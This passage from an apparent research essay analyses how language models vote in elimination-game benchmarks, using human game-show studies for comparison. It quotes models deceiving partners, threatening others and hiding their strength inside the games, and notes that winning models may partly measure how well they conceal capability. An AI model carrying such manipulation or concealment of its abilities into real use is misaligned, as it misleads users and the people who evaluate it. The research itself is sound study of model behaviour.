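O'Mara Kunz and colleagues doubt that beliefs about weakness explain the early votes. They asked 182 people to rate the strength and intelligence of 100 contestants from their cast photographs, and the ratings had no meaningful relationship with who left first. But tribemates learn a lot in a few days at camp that a photograph doesn't show, so these ratings are a weak test of what the voters believed.

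### How *Survivor* contestants concentrate their votes

Because *Survivor* contestants can talk before they vote, they don't need a title or a host to give them a target. Dreyer (2011), in *Learning from Popular Culture*, found that 96.7% of their elimination votes went to one of the top two targets at each vote. The share was lowest in the first season, at 90.1%, and reached 100% in *All-Stars*, a season of returning players.

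Some of this concentration would occur by chance in small groups. If four players voted at random, the top two targets would receive about 80% of the votes on average. Random votes in larger groups would be more scattered, so a 96.7% share is high. But it doesn't prove that the votes were strategic, since a tribe may sincerely agree on whom it wants gone.

Susan Hawk's vote at the final four of the first season is better evidence. The other three players were Kelly Wiglesworth, Richard Hatch and Rudy Boesch. Hawk disliked both Wiglesworth and Hatch, but she disliked Wiglesworth more and preferred Hatch to win. Hatch and Boesch voted against Hawk, and Wiglesworth voted against Hatch. If Hawk had voted against Wiglesworth, Hawk would have been eliminated with two votes, to one each for Hatch and Wiglesworth. She voted against Hatch instead, which forced a 2–2 tie, but she still finished fourth.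 According to Dreyer, Hawk had ten chances to vote against Wiglesworth that season and never did.

Dreyer also gives examples of contestants removing threats. In *All-Stars*, the first person to leave was Tina Wesson, who had won an earlier season by being well liked. Dreyer thinks the others saw her as more dangerous than Colby Donaldson, the stronger athlete she had beaten. Dreyer may be right, but a tribe that simply wanted to win challenges would also have removed her before him. Donaldson's exit is stronger evidence, because his tribe kept him while he was useful in challenges and voted him out shortly before the merge, when he would have started competing for individual immunity.

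### Why contestants spare the strong

Levitt offers three possible reasons why strong quiz contestants don't attract more votes at the end. Contestants may give in to the host, they may not know who has played best, or they may wrongly think that past answers are a poor guide to the final.

Before every vote, the host urges players to vote off the weakest link, and she is most insistent before the last one. Players who vote against someone strong often have to justify it in front of the audience. Early in the game, this attention could make them the next target. By the last vote they risk only embarrassment, but on national television that may be enough to deter them. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy suggest that the second-ranked player may be protecting a reputation. Antonovics and colleagues found that in the last vote of the American prime-time show, the worst performer of the round was more likely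 to be targeted, even after they controlled for the share of questions each player had answered correctly. That is consistent with pressure from the host, though they had only 81 votes to analyze.

Poor tracking of performance explains more of the evidence. Contestants have perhaps 30 seconds to choose, after a round of answering questions and watching the money. They may well remember who has just done badly and forget who did well four rounds ago, which would fit Levitt's last-vote results. A doctorate is much easier to remember, because contestants state their occupations on the show, and the votes against doctorate holders did switch. Poor tracking might also explain the result for the second-ranked player. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy worked out the rankings afterwards from recordings, and a contestant who doesn't know which rival is stronger may vote against the wrong one without overrating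 anything.

Still, forgetfulness alone should split the last votes about evenly between the stronger and weaker rivals. In Britain only 43% went against the stronger rival, and the share was below half for all three ranks. Something else must have drawn votes towards the weaker rival. It could have been the host's influence or the tie-break, which makes it risky to vote against the round's best performer. Overconfidence is also possible, but the main evidence for it is that assuming it improves the fit of one equilibrium.

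Language models in the two main benchmarks have no host to embarrass them, and they can reread earlier parts of the game. If they also spare strong players, embarrassment or forgetting won't explain it. But they aren't given a count of right and wrong answers, so they may have even more trouble identifying strong players than human contestants do.

Even when contestants want to target the strong, it is hard to see this in television data. By the last vote of the quiz, earlier votes have removed many of the weakest players, and the three who remain are more alike. In Levitt's sample, the spread in their past performance was a little over half what it was in the middle rounds. On *Survivor*, immunity can protect the strongest players when the others most want them gone. Ozzy Lusth won six of the eight individual immunity challenges in his season, including the last three, and reached the final.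 His rivals may have recognized the threat but had no chance to vote against him.

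## Which cues make a language model call another player a threat

Language models in an elimination game often explain a vote by calling the target a threat. They use the word for at least five different things, as these lines from the Elimination Game's logs illustrate:

| What makes the player a threat | How it could cost the voter the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The player outplays the voter later | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds" |
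| Allies | The player can bring several votes against the voter | o1: "I suspect they're consolidating influence" |
| Jury appeal | The player beats the voter in the last vote | DeepSeek R1: "P2's jury appeal outweighs ours" |
| Unpredictability | The voter can't count on the player's vote | Qwen 2.5 Max: "P2 is a wildcard now" |
| Hostility | The player is likely to vote against the voter | Gemini 2.0 Pro: "P4 is now actively campaigning for *my* elimination" |

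The first three cues can help a player win. Hostility doesn't, but it can make even a weak player dangerous to one particular voter. Suppose five players are left, and each of your four opponents would independently vote against you with probability 1/4. The chance that at least three of them do, forming a majority against you, is about 5%. If one opponent is certain to vote against you, only two of the other three need to join, and the chance rises to about 16%.

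Whether an unpredictable player is a threat depends on the voter's position. Members of the bloc that controls the vote have reason to worry about someone who might switch sides, but a player they are about to vote out should welcome that person.

### Power and threat

International relations scholars draw a similar distinction between power and threat. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states tend to join forces against the most powerful state. Stephen Walt amended this in 1987, arguing that they join forces against the most threatening one. A powerful state that is content with its borders may worry its neighbours less than a weaker one that wants their land.

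Dreyer illustrates the difference with the *Survivor* season in which the well-liked Tina Wesson beat Colby Donaldson, who had reached the final by winning the last five immunity challenges. For anyone else to win, the players had to vote out Wesson as well as Donaldson. In Dreyer's terms, voting out a strong competitor like Donaldson is balancing against power, and voting out a well-liked player like Wesson is balancing against threat.

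The analogy is a little loose. Walt's threatening states have aggressive intentions, whereas Wesson was dangerous because she was likeable, which is a form of power when a jury votes. The closest match to Walt's aggressive state is a player who keeps voting against you.

Voting out a powerful player is also more urgent on *Survivor* than in the models' games, because the player may win immunity from the next vote. Tyson Apostal won two immunity challenges in a row in a later season, and when he lost the next one, his rivals discussed removing him. "We might not get another chance", one of them said. The two main benchmarks for language models have no immunity, so a voter who spares a strong player this round can still vote against it in the next.

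Dreyer describes a third response to power, siding with it. International relations scholars call this bandwagoning, and *Survivor* tribes do it when they keep strong players until the merge. In the models' games, a strong ally can still protect a player. In one Elimination Game log, Gemini 2.0 Pro planned to offer P5 a guaranteed place in the final three and told its partner, "We're their shield."

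### What models write when they vote

In March 2025, lechmazur grouped the vote rationales from the Elimination Game and posted short summaries of why players had removed particular models. This is the largest published collection of such reasons, but the best performers then were GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may give different reasons.

In four of the five summaries that cover first-round eliminations, voters objected to the target's eagerness to form alliances. Some voters thought Amazon Nova Pro's efforts to build trust might be manipulative, and others called Llama 3.3 70B's early interest in alliances a danger for later. Voters made the opposite complaint about QwQ-32B, that it was too cautious about alliances and too concerned with protecting itself.

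Voters also objected to how players wrote. They called Mistral Small 3's messages generic or too similar to other players', and some found Llama 3.3 70B's messages vague. In the 2026 game that Murphy excerpts, ZJLW gave a similar reason, saying it had voted against WGWF in round 1 for "coasting on consensus".

Models had more history to draw on when they explained why they had voted against a private chat partner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited alliances that might come to dominate the game, influence over votes and the chance that the partner would win the final. MiniMax-Text-01 cited partners who were making strong connections too quickly. In one log, Llama 3.3 70B gave a reason outside the usual categories, which was that its private talks with P4 had gone well, so P4 now knew how it thought.

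Pairs attracted votes too. Voters described Gemini 2.0 Flash's close partnership with another player as a potential bloc they needed to break up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a more precise reason for splitting a pair, arguing that P1 and P8 "would likely choose each other over us in the final three". This is a good strategic reason because it identifies the later vote the pair would affect.

A few rationales had little to do with danger. Some voters chose to eliminate GPT-4o mini because they thought this was less likely to earn them strong enemies. Others suspected it of having formed alliances before the game, although the published rules don't provide for any conversation beforehand.

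Models also present themselves as harmless, which suggests that they expect others to vote against threats. In one tie-break, Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued that having no established alliance made it "less threatening to the remaining players' endgame". o1 promised to be an ally "who won't overshadow your own strategies".

### One trait, opposite verdicts

In these rationales, voters hold the same trait against one player and count it in another's favor. Adaptability is the clearest example. Voters gave it as a reason to remove DeepSeek R1, Qwen 2.5 Max and Claude 3.5 Haiku. But some voted against Amazon Nova Pro because it wasn't adaptable enough, and some who voted against Gemini 2.0 Flash said they preferred players who had shown more adaptability.

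Voters can consistently treat a flexible player as either useful or dangerous, depending on whether they expect to win that player's vote. But in that case the voter's relationship with the player determines the vote, and "adaptable" is only the word the voter uses to describe that relationship.

Nearly every player also claimed to be adaptable, so the trait is a poor explanation for why voters picked one of them. Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote that public statements had become noise because "Everyone is saying the same things". Players also sometimes spread the label to influence votes. DeepSeek R1 told a partner, "Highlight P2's adaptability as unpredictability to P3/P6." If P3 then wrote that it had voted against P2 for being unpredictable, that reason would reflect DeepSeek R1's persuasion as well as P3's judgement.

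Models also interpret similar wording in two ways, as a sign of danger or of weakness. Claude 3.5 Haiku found the public statements of P2 and P6 "suspiciously similar", as though the two were secretly working together. Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed that P5's message resembled P3's and concluded that P5 was probably a follower with no strategy of its own.

In Murphy's sample game, QSZX correctly took similar wording as a sign of coordination. PXBB wrote in its pitch that it and XTFR had "explicitly aligned on a simple trigger" for choosing a target. But language models tend to write alike even when they haven't coordinated, so this cue probably produces many false alarms.

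FDDZ made a different mistake in the same round. It voted against ZJLW because it believed that ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB had cast the three votes against its ally QSZX in round 2. ZJLW had said in its pitch that it voted against HQKM that round, and the vote count supports this. XTFR and PXBB both said they had voted against QSZX, and HQKM couldn't vote against itself, so the three votes against HQKM must have come from QSZX, FDDZ and ZJLW. In trying to protect QSZX, FDDZ therefore voted against a player that had just helped to save it.

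The summaries describe high- and low-ranked models in similar terms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third of the 24 models on lechmazur's leaderboard and Qwen 2.5 Max ranked 23rd, yet voters called both long-term threats with strong alliances and an adaptable style. Voters may be unable to tell who is strong. Another possible explanation is that the leaderboard ranks models by how long they last, so a strong player would also rank low if everyone feared it and voted it out early. To find out whether models remove the strongest players, we need counts of their votes and a measure of strength that doesn't depend on survival.

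### When players can see the names

Players in both main benchmarks have anonymous labels, so they can't vote against a model because of its reputation. The labels may not hide identity completely, since Murphy found that jurors tended to favor finalists from their own provider. The company Opper has run small polls with visible names. Each poll is a single conversation, so the results are anecdotal, but they give some idea of what anonymity prevents.

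Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 8 models* asked the models to choose from a list of names and told them that the one with the most votes would be eliminated. GPT received five votes, Grok two and Gemini one. Grok 4.1 Fast voted against GPT because of its "massive user base", and Kimi K2.5 called it the "biggest long-term threat" because it was the most established and widely used. Being widely used or established would not help GPT win an elimination game. GPT may still have been a sensible target, since OpenAI's models hold the top three places in Murphy's ranking, but no model mentioned that kind of strength.

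Fame also served as a focal point. Claude Opus 4.6 voted against Gemini partly because it expected others to choose a well-known name, and GPT-5.4 gave a similar reason for choosing Grok. A model that votes this way may not think the target is dangerous. The other answers are reasons not to read too much into the poll. DeepSeek V3.2 began its explanation with "As Claude", and Sonar Pro objected to the exercise, then voted against GPT because the format required a vote.

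In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models*, the models played the first round of a *Survivor*-style game for a $1 million charity prize and could revise their votes after reading each other's arguments. Fame mattered much less this time. The first votes were split among five targets, but the final vote was five against Grok and one against Claude. Most of the voters said Grok's provocative persona would make stable alliances impossible. GPT-5.4 argued that removing the strongest player could make sense later but was "premature" in round 1.

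Kimi cast its final vote against the player it thought was about to lose, rather than the one it thought was strongest. It first voted against GPT, and at the end it still called GPT the greatest long-term threat. But Sonar had targeted Kimi, and nobody else was voting against GPT, so Kimi joined the majority against Grok to protect itself.

Sonar Pro voted against Claude in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 5 models* partly because Claude had been the aggressor in the previous round, though Sonar Pro also mentioned Claude's capability. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 5 models*, Kimi voted against Claude largely because Claude already had a vote against it.

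### Whether the stated reason caused the vote

Even a clear reason may not explain the vote. Both benchmarks require models to give one, so a model that picked a target almost at random or followed someone else will still produce a reason.

A language model writes its text from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after a choice can't have produced it. In the round 3 votes that Murphy reprints, four of the five players named their target before explaining why, although hidden reasoning beforehand may have produced their choices. The fifth, FDDZ, compared its options before naming a target. Murphy's logs include the models' reasoning where providers make it available, so researchers could check whether it gives the same reasons as the stated rationale.

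A model may also call a player a threat because somebody else suggested voting against that player. In their versions of *Survivor* and Dead Last, He and colleagues found that after one player publicly called for a vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to that person, compared with 24% expected by chance. Some callers were presumably naming a player the others already meant to remove, so the call's own effect may be smaller. But when the researchers replayed the *Survivor* games without discussion, the share of votes against the eliminated player fell from 78% to 62%, not far above the 55% that random voting would give. Most of the models were small or old. Still, a voter who follows a call and then describes the target as "unpredictable" may be justifying someone else's choice.

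Hostility can also outweigh the qualities that players say they care about. In *Spyfall*, everyone except a spy knows a secret location, and players question each other to find the spy. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) describes matches in which a spy accused innocent players, who then voted the spy out in retaliation, no matter how good the spy's earlier answers had been.

A model can also exaggerate weak evidence to justify an answer. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo read games of Mafia, which is similar to Werewolf, and had to name the two players secretly working for the mafia. In one game it needed a second suspect and had little evidence against anyone, so it made a weak case against the wrong player. Voters in round 1 of an elimination game are in a similar position, since they must name someone and know almost nothing.

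Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models Werewolf transcripts as a player on the villagers' side would have seen them. They asked 16 questions about one suspect, including how likely that player was to be the werewolf and whether the model would vote against them in a last round. For the most capable models, the stated probability alone predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. It predicted weak models' answers much less well.

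So a strong model's vote can follow from an opinion that it will state if asked. But these votes were hypothetical, and the question of whether the suspect was the werewolf had a correct answer. There is no such answer to whether a player is a "threat", and a player in a live game may have reasons to hide its opinion. For a closer test in an elimination game, researchers could privately ask each model, before it votes, how likely it would be to win after each possible elimination. They could then check whether it votes for the elimination it rated best.

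Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same suspect several times, giving a probability each time. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which reasoning the model had just written. If that holds for elimination games, a model might have written a different rationale in the same situation, perhaps with a different target.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a system that records when a player in the game Werewolf votes against someone other than its top suspect. Such a vote may be a mistake, but it may also be a sensible response to information missing from the player's ranking of suspects, or a deliberate tactic, as when a werewolf votes against a teammate to look innocent. Kimi's vote against Grok would count as a tactic.

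### Predicting the ballot

The published summaries lack detail, which is a more basic problem than honesty. Gemini 2.0 Flash had played 459 games by March 2025, but a two-sentence summary covers all of its first-round exits. The summary omits how many voters gave each reason and whether the players they spared had the same traits. The individual quotes are even less representative, because lechmazur chose them to be entertaining.

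The full logs are a better source. Anand's *A Game of Bots* shows how to sample messages from the Elimination Game with a single command, and Murphy has published the logs of Agent Island. Each game of Agent Island has 25 elimination votes (7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3), so the 999 games contain almost 25,000. That is enough to try to predict whom each player votes against without using the rationales.

A choice model does this by giving every possible target a score. If u(j) is the score of player j, then

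probability of a vote against j = exp(u(j)) / sum of exp(u(k)) over every possible target k.

The score adds up the cues, each multiplied by a weight that researchers estimate from the ballots:

u(j) = a × (votes j is known to have cast against the voter) + b × (votes j received last round) + c × (length of j's messages) + d × (1 if j is the voter's partner, otherwise 0) + e × (j's skill).

If four possible targets are identical, each has a 25% chance of receiving the vote. One of them might then admit to having voted against the voter. If that admission quadruples exp(u(j)), matching Antonovics and colleagues' estimate for quiz contestants, that target's probability rises to 4/(4 + 3), or 57%. Researchers could compare this effect with the effect of skill to see whether models that write about strength actually vote for revenge.

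Ballots are secret, so an analysis of threat cues should include only votes that the voter could have known about. Message length is worth measuring because Claude 3.5 Sonnet once suspected a player whose message was "notably longer and more elaborate". Player labels may also matter. A Hacker News comment, apparently by lechmazur, mentions signs that P1 does better than P8, although the order of conversation is random.

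Researchers need to measure skill outside the game, because elimination-game ratings already reflect who got voted out. He et al. found a correlation of 0.89 between models' overall ratings in their collection of games and their scores on ToMBench, a test of reasoning about what other people know and believe. However, the result covers only ten models and combines many kinds of game.

Elimination votes need the same statistical treatment as in Murphy's study of jurors. That study gives each provider its own baseline, so that a generally popular provider doesn't distort the result. It also accounts for dependence between votes in the same game, which matters here because five votes against one player may reflect a single successful campaign.

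A choice model still can't prove that a cue caused a vote, since players who send long messages, for example, might also make the most deals. But with language models, researchers can go back to the moment before a vote, change one message and rerun the vote many times, which is impossible with human contestants. They could replace "adaptable" with "steady" in P3's statement, or delete P3's admission that it had voted against P5. If P5 keeps voting against P3 after the first change but stops after the second, hostility was the cue that mattered, even if P5 gave adaptability as its reason.

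## Whether models remove the strongest players

A model can write at length about threats and still vote out someone harmless. The published results look quite different from what would be expected if models recognized the strongest players and voted them out. If they did, those players would leave early or in the middle of the game, and wins would be spread more evenly than skill.

### How often a feared player would win

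Two of the seven players in Agent Island reach the final. If voters ignored strength, each player would reach it in 2/7 of its games, or about 29%. Even a player that every jury preferred would therefore win at most 29% of its games, and it would win fewer if the others were trying to remove it.

Suppose a player wins 80% of the finals it reaches, and its chance of elimination in each round is a fixed multiple of an equal share of the risk (1/7 in the first round, 1/6 in the second, and so on).

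| Risk of leaving each round | Reaches the final | Wins the game |
|---|---|---|
| Twice an equal share | 5% | 4% |
| 1.5 times an equal share | 13% | 10% |
| Equal share | 29% | 23% |
| Half an equal share | 56% | 45% |

At 1.5 times the equal share, this excellent finalist wins less often than the 14% expected for each of seven identical players. Voters can therefore cancel a strong player's advantage without being very good at spotting threats.

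### Win rates in Agent Island

GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. These are some of the results from Murphy's 999 games, with skill estimated from who won against which opponents:

| Model | Estimated skill | Games | Wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 152 | 68 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 249 | 77 | 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.86 | 246 | 69 | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 254 | 68 | 27% |
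| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 268 | 58 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.13 | 275 | 37 | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.59 | 289 | 22 | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 0.26 | 52 | 2 | 4% |

The top four models filled 13% of the places across all the games and won 28% of the games. The ten lowest-ranked of the 49 models won 5 times in 309 appearances, but would have won about 44 times if every player had an equal chance.

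GPT-5.5's lead is unlikely to be luck. Murphy's figures imply a 99.8% probability that it is a better player than GPT-5.2, although the 95% ranges for their skill overlap a little (3.73 to 7.97 for GPT-5.5 and 2.07 to 4.57 for GPT-5.2). The order of the next two models is much less certain, with about a 66% probability that GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-5.3 Codex.

If voters treated GPT-5.5 like any other player, it would win at most 29% of its games, even if the jury chose it in every final. It won 45% of its 152 games, and the plausible range for its true win rate is about 37% to 53%, so success with the jury is unlikely to explain its record alone. It must have survived all five votes in at least 45% of its games. On the assumption behind the first table, its risk of leaving at each vote was at most about two-thirds of an equal share, and lower if it lost some finals.

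GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 are close to the ceiling, so the same argument is weaker for them. They either won nearly every final they reached or, as seems more likely, reached the final more often than they would have under random voting.

### What the win rates leave open

Murphy's skill estimates come from wins, so using them to judge whether voters remove the strongest players is circular. If its opponents had regularly removed GPT-5.5 in round 1, it would have a low estimate and wouldn't count as a strong player that voters had failed to stop.

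A model's size and generation are a rough measure of its strength, independent of the game. Anthropic's models come in three sizes, with Opus the largest and Haiku the smallest. Opus 4.7, 4.6 and 4.5 won 22%, 21% and 19% of their games. Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5 won 16% and 11%, Haiku 4.5 won 10%, and the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 8%. Newer models won more often than older ones of the same size, and Sonnet 4.5 won slightly more often than Haiku 4.5. Effective threat removal should have narrowed these gaps or even reversed the order. OpenAI's models follow the pattern less closely, since GPT-5.2 did better than the newer GPT-5.4, but its small models o3-mini and o4-mini won only 4 of their combined 85 games.

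That last figure also makes favoritism an unlikely explanation. Jurors tend to favor finalists from their own provider. If OpenAI's models also spared each other in the elimination votes, GPT-5.5 would have benefited, but so would o3-mini and o4-mini.

Players get new anonymous labels in every game, which is a good reason not to expect much threat removal in round 1. But the labels can't fully explain the result, because voters who knew nothing would have left GPT-5.5 at or below 29%. Something the voters could see led them to vote against players other than GPT-5.5.

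One candidate is the quality of the pitches. XTFR, the runner-up in Murphy's sample game, told the jury that it had voted every round against the player with the weakest case. With three players left, it removed ZJLW because it found ZJLW's last pitch "slightly less operational" than PXBB's. If that was its real reason, XTFR chose to face the better speaker in a contest that speeches would help decide, and it lost. A voter who follows this rule protects the strongest player in every round, including the one where it costs the most. (XTFR was trying to impress jurors when it gave this account, so it had a reason to leave out anything more calculating.)

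It's also possible that voters try to remove threats but target the wrong players. In the early proposal for the game, Murphy wrote of a need to "fly under the radar". If voters target whoever looks dangerous, the winners will be dangerous models that don't look dangerous, and a high skill estimate will partly measure how well a model hides its strength. Win rates can't distinguish this from voters choosing to keep strong players, because the best player survives either way.

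It is unclear whether models would remove the strongest player if they could identify it. Names were visible in the six-model vote against Grok in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, and GPT received no votes against it. GPT-5.4 wanted to keep cautious players because they are "easier to bargain with". But this was one conversation about a first elimination.

It is also hard to tell from the win rate when GPT-5.5 tended to be voted out. It could have left first in two of every seven games, twice its equal share, and still won 45% overall. It would then have had to reach the final in at least 63% of the games in which it survived the first vote, compared with 33% under random voting. Or it could have reached the last three in every game, and its two opponents could then have voted it out in up to 55% of games. In that case, its opponents would have ignored the threat for four rounds and then voted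 quite competently at the end.

The shielding argument can justify sometimes leaving the strongest player in the game, since the second-strongest may need that player to draw votes. But this helps the second-strongest only if someone eliminates the strongest player before the final.

Murphy also points out that the models receive no explicit reward for winning. They may therefore have little reason to vote out a good opponent, and might vote differently if winning were rewarded.

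### The Elimination Game in early 2025

The Elimination Game's leaderboard from March 2025 is now mostly of historical interest. lechmazur ranked 24 models by how long they lasted:

| Rank | Model | Games | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 Preview | 306 | 0.62 |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended thinking) | 273 | 0.61 |
| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 458 | 0.60 |
| 5 | DeepSeek R1 | 434 | 0.54 |
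| 9 | o1 | 404 | 0.51 |
| 21 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 458 | 0.44 |
| 23 | Qwen 2.5 Max | 266 | 0.38 |
| 24 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 459 | 0.38 |

A model's points seem to be the share of its seven opponents that it outlasted. If so, GPT-4.5 finished between third and fourth place on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash between fifth and sixth. Random voting would give every model an average place of 4.5.

General ability seems less closely linked to survival here than in Agent Island. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the best models of their day, but so were o1, which came ninth, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came 21st. Opponents may have recognized some strong models and removed them, or those models may have been strong at other things but bad at this game. Some of the Gemini messages in the logs were likely to antagonize other players. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash told one player, "Vote P6 or I vote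 you."

Two of the top five models in the Elimination Game also appear in Agent Island, a later benchmark of 49 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended thinking) was fourth in the Elimination Game and is 28th in Agent Island. DeepSeek R1 was fifth, and its updated May 2025 version is 42nd. The rules differ, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, if opponents were good at removing the strongest players, a model that had become one of the weaker ones should have survived more easily.

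lechmazur also counted how often each model was the first to leave. This comes closer to the question, but the counts are hard to interpret without more work. At random, a model leaves first in one game out of eight, which would be 18 times for QwQ-32B, with 144 games, and 63 times for MiniMax-Text-01, with 502. So the counts need dividing by the number of games. lechmazur's own comment is that a high count may reflect "poor alliances or threatening strategy", and these are opposite explanations. A model with poor alliances is an easy target, whereas one with a threatening strategy is a player that others have reason to fear.

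The five models in lechmazur's summaries of first-round exits ranked 11th, 12th, 14th, 22nd and 24th. This is weak evidence about whether models remove the strongest players, because the five are only examples and every early exit lowers a model's rank.

The quoted messages suggest that strong players can survive the early votes because models propose voting out weaker or less predictable players instead. Mistral Small 3 called P1 and P2 "strong contenders", then proposed voting against P4 or P7, which it thought might be less predictable. DeepSeek R1 agreed that P1 and P5 could form a bloc, but warned that "targeting them early risks retaliation" and suggested targeting quieter players. o1 wanted to gather votes against P4 or P8 because they might be "easier targets". Llama 3.3 70B presented such votes as an achievement: "I've contributed to the elimination of weaker players."

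These models voted to eliminate someone other than the players they thought were strong. This may be reasonable, because a vote removes a player only if enough others join it, and it is easier to find votes against a player with few allies. But if everyone reasons this way in every round, the strong players reach the final.

Openly looking for strong players can also get a model voted out. According to lechmazur's summary, voters removed Gemini 2.0 Flash in round 1 partly because of its focus on "identifying strong players". A model that sees this happen has a reason to keep its own assessments private, and if it does, it can't coordinate with voters who share them.

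There are exceptions. o3-mini proposed targeting "a major threat" and leaned towards P3, which it described as confident and adaptable. Late in the game, some models also gave reasons based on the final vote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the jury might prefer its ally P7 and suggested turning on P7, and Gemini 2.0 Flash warned a player that P6 "will beat you in the final vote". These quotes were hand-picked, so they don't show how common either kind of reasoning was.

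### Outgoing characters in the Pennsylvania games

Thudium and colleagues avoided the circularity by giving characters their advantages before the game began. Their main experiment compared four designs, all running on GPT-4: a basic agent, one that also set itself goals each round, one that also wrote impressions of the other players, and one that did both. Each game had two characters of each design.

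Over 23 games, the designs finished in about the same places, with differences well within what chance would produce (p = 0.48). The analysis left out the first character eliminated in each game because the first vote was close to random.

Effective threat removal could produce this result, since better players would do no better than others. The goal-setting design finished faster than the basic agent in a separate game with no voting, where agents searched a jungle for a hidden idol, and voters might have cancelled out that advantage here. A simpler explanation is that planning a search doesn't help much in a game of alliances, and 23 games are too few to detect a small effect.

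The next experiment varied personality. Three characters were "charismatic", meaning outgoing and confident, and three were "aloof". The charismatic characters started conversations three to four times as often, so they were much more conspicuous. A charismatic character won in 14 of the 17 games (82%), compared with the half expected if all six had equal chances. The charismatic characters' average finishing place was 2.8, compared with 4.2 for the aloof characters.

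Each charismatic character won 27% of its games, against 6% for each aloof character, which suggests that voters did not treat the most prominent players as threats. GPT-4's own tendencies may have helped the charismatic characters. The researchers found that characters tended to agree with whoever they were talking to and often changed their minds about their allies, which would favor a player who talks to everyone.

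The advantage disappeared when two charismatic characters played against four aloof ones. The charismatic pair won 7 of 21 games, the third that chance would give them. Thudium and colleagues suggest that aloof characters are harder to charm and often walk away from conversations. Being outgoing therefore isn't a reliable way to win, but there is no sign that the other players singled out the charismatic pair for elimination.

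Charisma isn't quite the same as strength. All six characters ran on the same model, GPT-4, which is now very old. In these games, prominence didn't attract enough votes to hurt a player, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when one player is much more capable than the rest.

### Counting votes against skill

A direct test would relate the votes each player receives to a measure of its skill, one round at a time, as Levitt did for quiz contestants. Since the average player receives one vote, the simplest version is

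votes against player i = 1 + b × (skill of i − average skill of the players left) + error,

with a separate b for each round. If b is negative, voters are removing weak players. If it is positive, they are removing strong ones. With skill measured in standard deviations, Levitt's early rounds correspond to a b of about −0.5. Models that remove threats from the start should have a positive b throughout, while models that wait should have a b near zero that rises towards the end.

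To measure skill, researchers could start with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Murphy mentions. It combines many benchmarks into one score and can compare models that took different tests, but a model that is good at mathematics may still be poor at winning jury votes. Researchers could also use the share of finals a model won in other games. This is a closer measure of the threat a model poses to other players, but it is available only for models that reached enough finals.

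Round 1 would give the cleanest result, because the software draws the players at random and no earlier vote has changed who is left. If voting were random, GPT-5.5 would leave first in about 22 of its 152 games. A count above 30 would be good evidence that opponents recognized it early, and a count below 13 would mean that they preferred to remove someone else.

None of the public-log analyses described so far tests whether models remove the strongest players. Murphy's regression covers only the jury's votes, and Anand suggested asking a language model to pick the three scariest messages from a sample.

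Results from other voting games are hard to apply to elimination games. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf. Patel (2026) explains in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* that the good team votes each day to execute a suspected member of the evil team. A strong player on your own side is an asset, so the daytime votes are weak evidence of whether models remove threats. The killings at night might be better evidence. The Demon, who leads the evil team, knows its teammates and secretly chooses a victim each night, so it can kill the most dangerous opponent without persuading anyone.

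In Agent Island, the vote with three players left is the easiest to compare with human play. Each voter has only two possible targets, so researchers need only count how often it chose the stronger one. Murphy's games contain 2,997 of these votes. British quiz contestants chose the stronger player in 43% of 300 votes.

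## How voting blocs form and control a vote

Several players may all see that one opponent is the strongest and still fail to remove it, because enough of them have to vote for it in the same round. In Agent Island, they can coordinate their votes in the sidebars or by hinting at a target in their pitches.

### Pacts, joint targets and lasting blocs

A no-vote pact, in which two players agree not to vote for each other, only rules out one target for each of them. Players can also agree on a joint target for one round, with no obligation afterwards. Members of a lasting alliance agree on targets round after round and usually expect protection from each other too. One-round deals and lasting alliances both count as voting blocs, but only a lasting alliance lets a player plan beyond the next vote.

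A player can have several of these agreements at once. In one of lechmazur's logs, DeepSeek R1 told its partners that P6 had committed to voting against P3, then added, "keep P6 trusting until we pivot". P6 shared their target for that round but was not part of their longer plan.

With n players left, each player has n − 1 possible targets and must vote against one of them, so it can keep at most n − 2 no-vote pacts. For example, a player with four opponents and four pacts has to break one.

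Models may well make more pacts than they can keep, because they agree so easily. Thudium and colleagues found that GPT-4 characters instructed to disagree often did so in their first line of dialogue, then drifted towards a compromise or an alliance. A model's agreement to a pact is therefore weak evidence of how it will vote.

The best counts of what models propose come from He and colleagues, who used a language model to label 4,769 speeches from 90 games of their *Survivor* and 150 of Dead Last. These included 1,898 calls for a joint vote against a named player and 796 declarations of an alliance with a named player, 322 of them by GPT-5-mini. The other nine models called for a joint target more than three times as often as they declared an ally. Both games go from six players to three, which leaves little time for a lasting bloc to benefit its members, so the balance between joint targets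 and alliances may be different in longer games.

### How many votes a bloc needs

Suppose b of the n voters form a bloc and all vote against the same outsider. The other n − b voters can cast at most n − b votes against any one member of the bloc. The bloc therefore always eliminates its target if b is greater than n − b, or more than half the votes. For example, a bloc of three in a group of five can eliminate its target however the other two vote.

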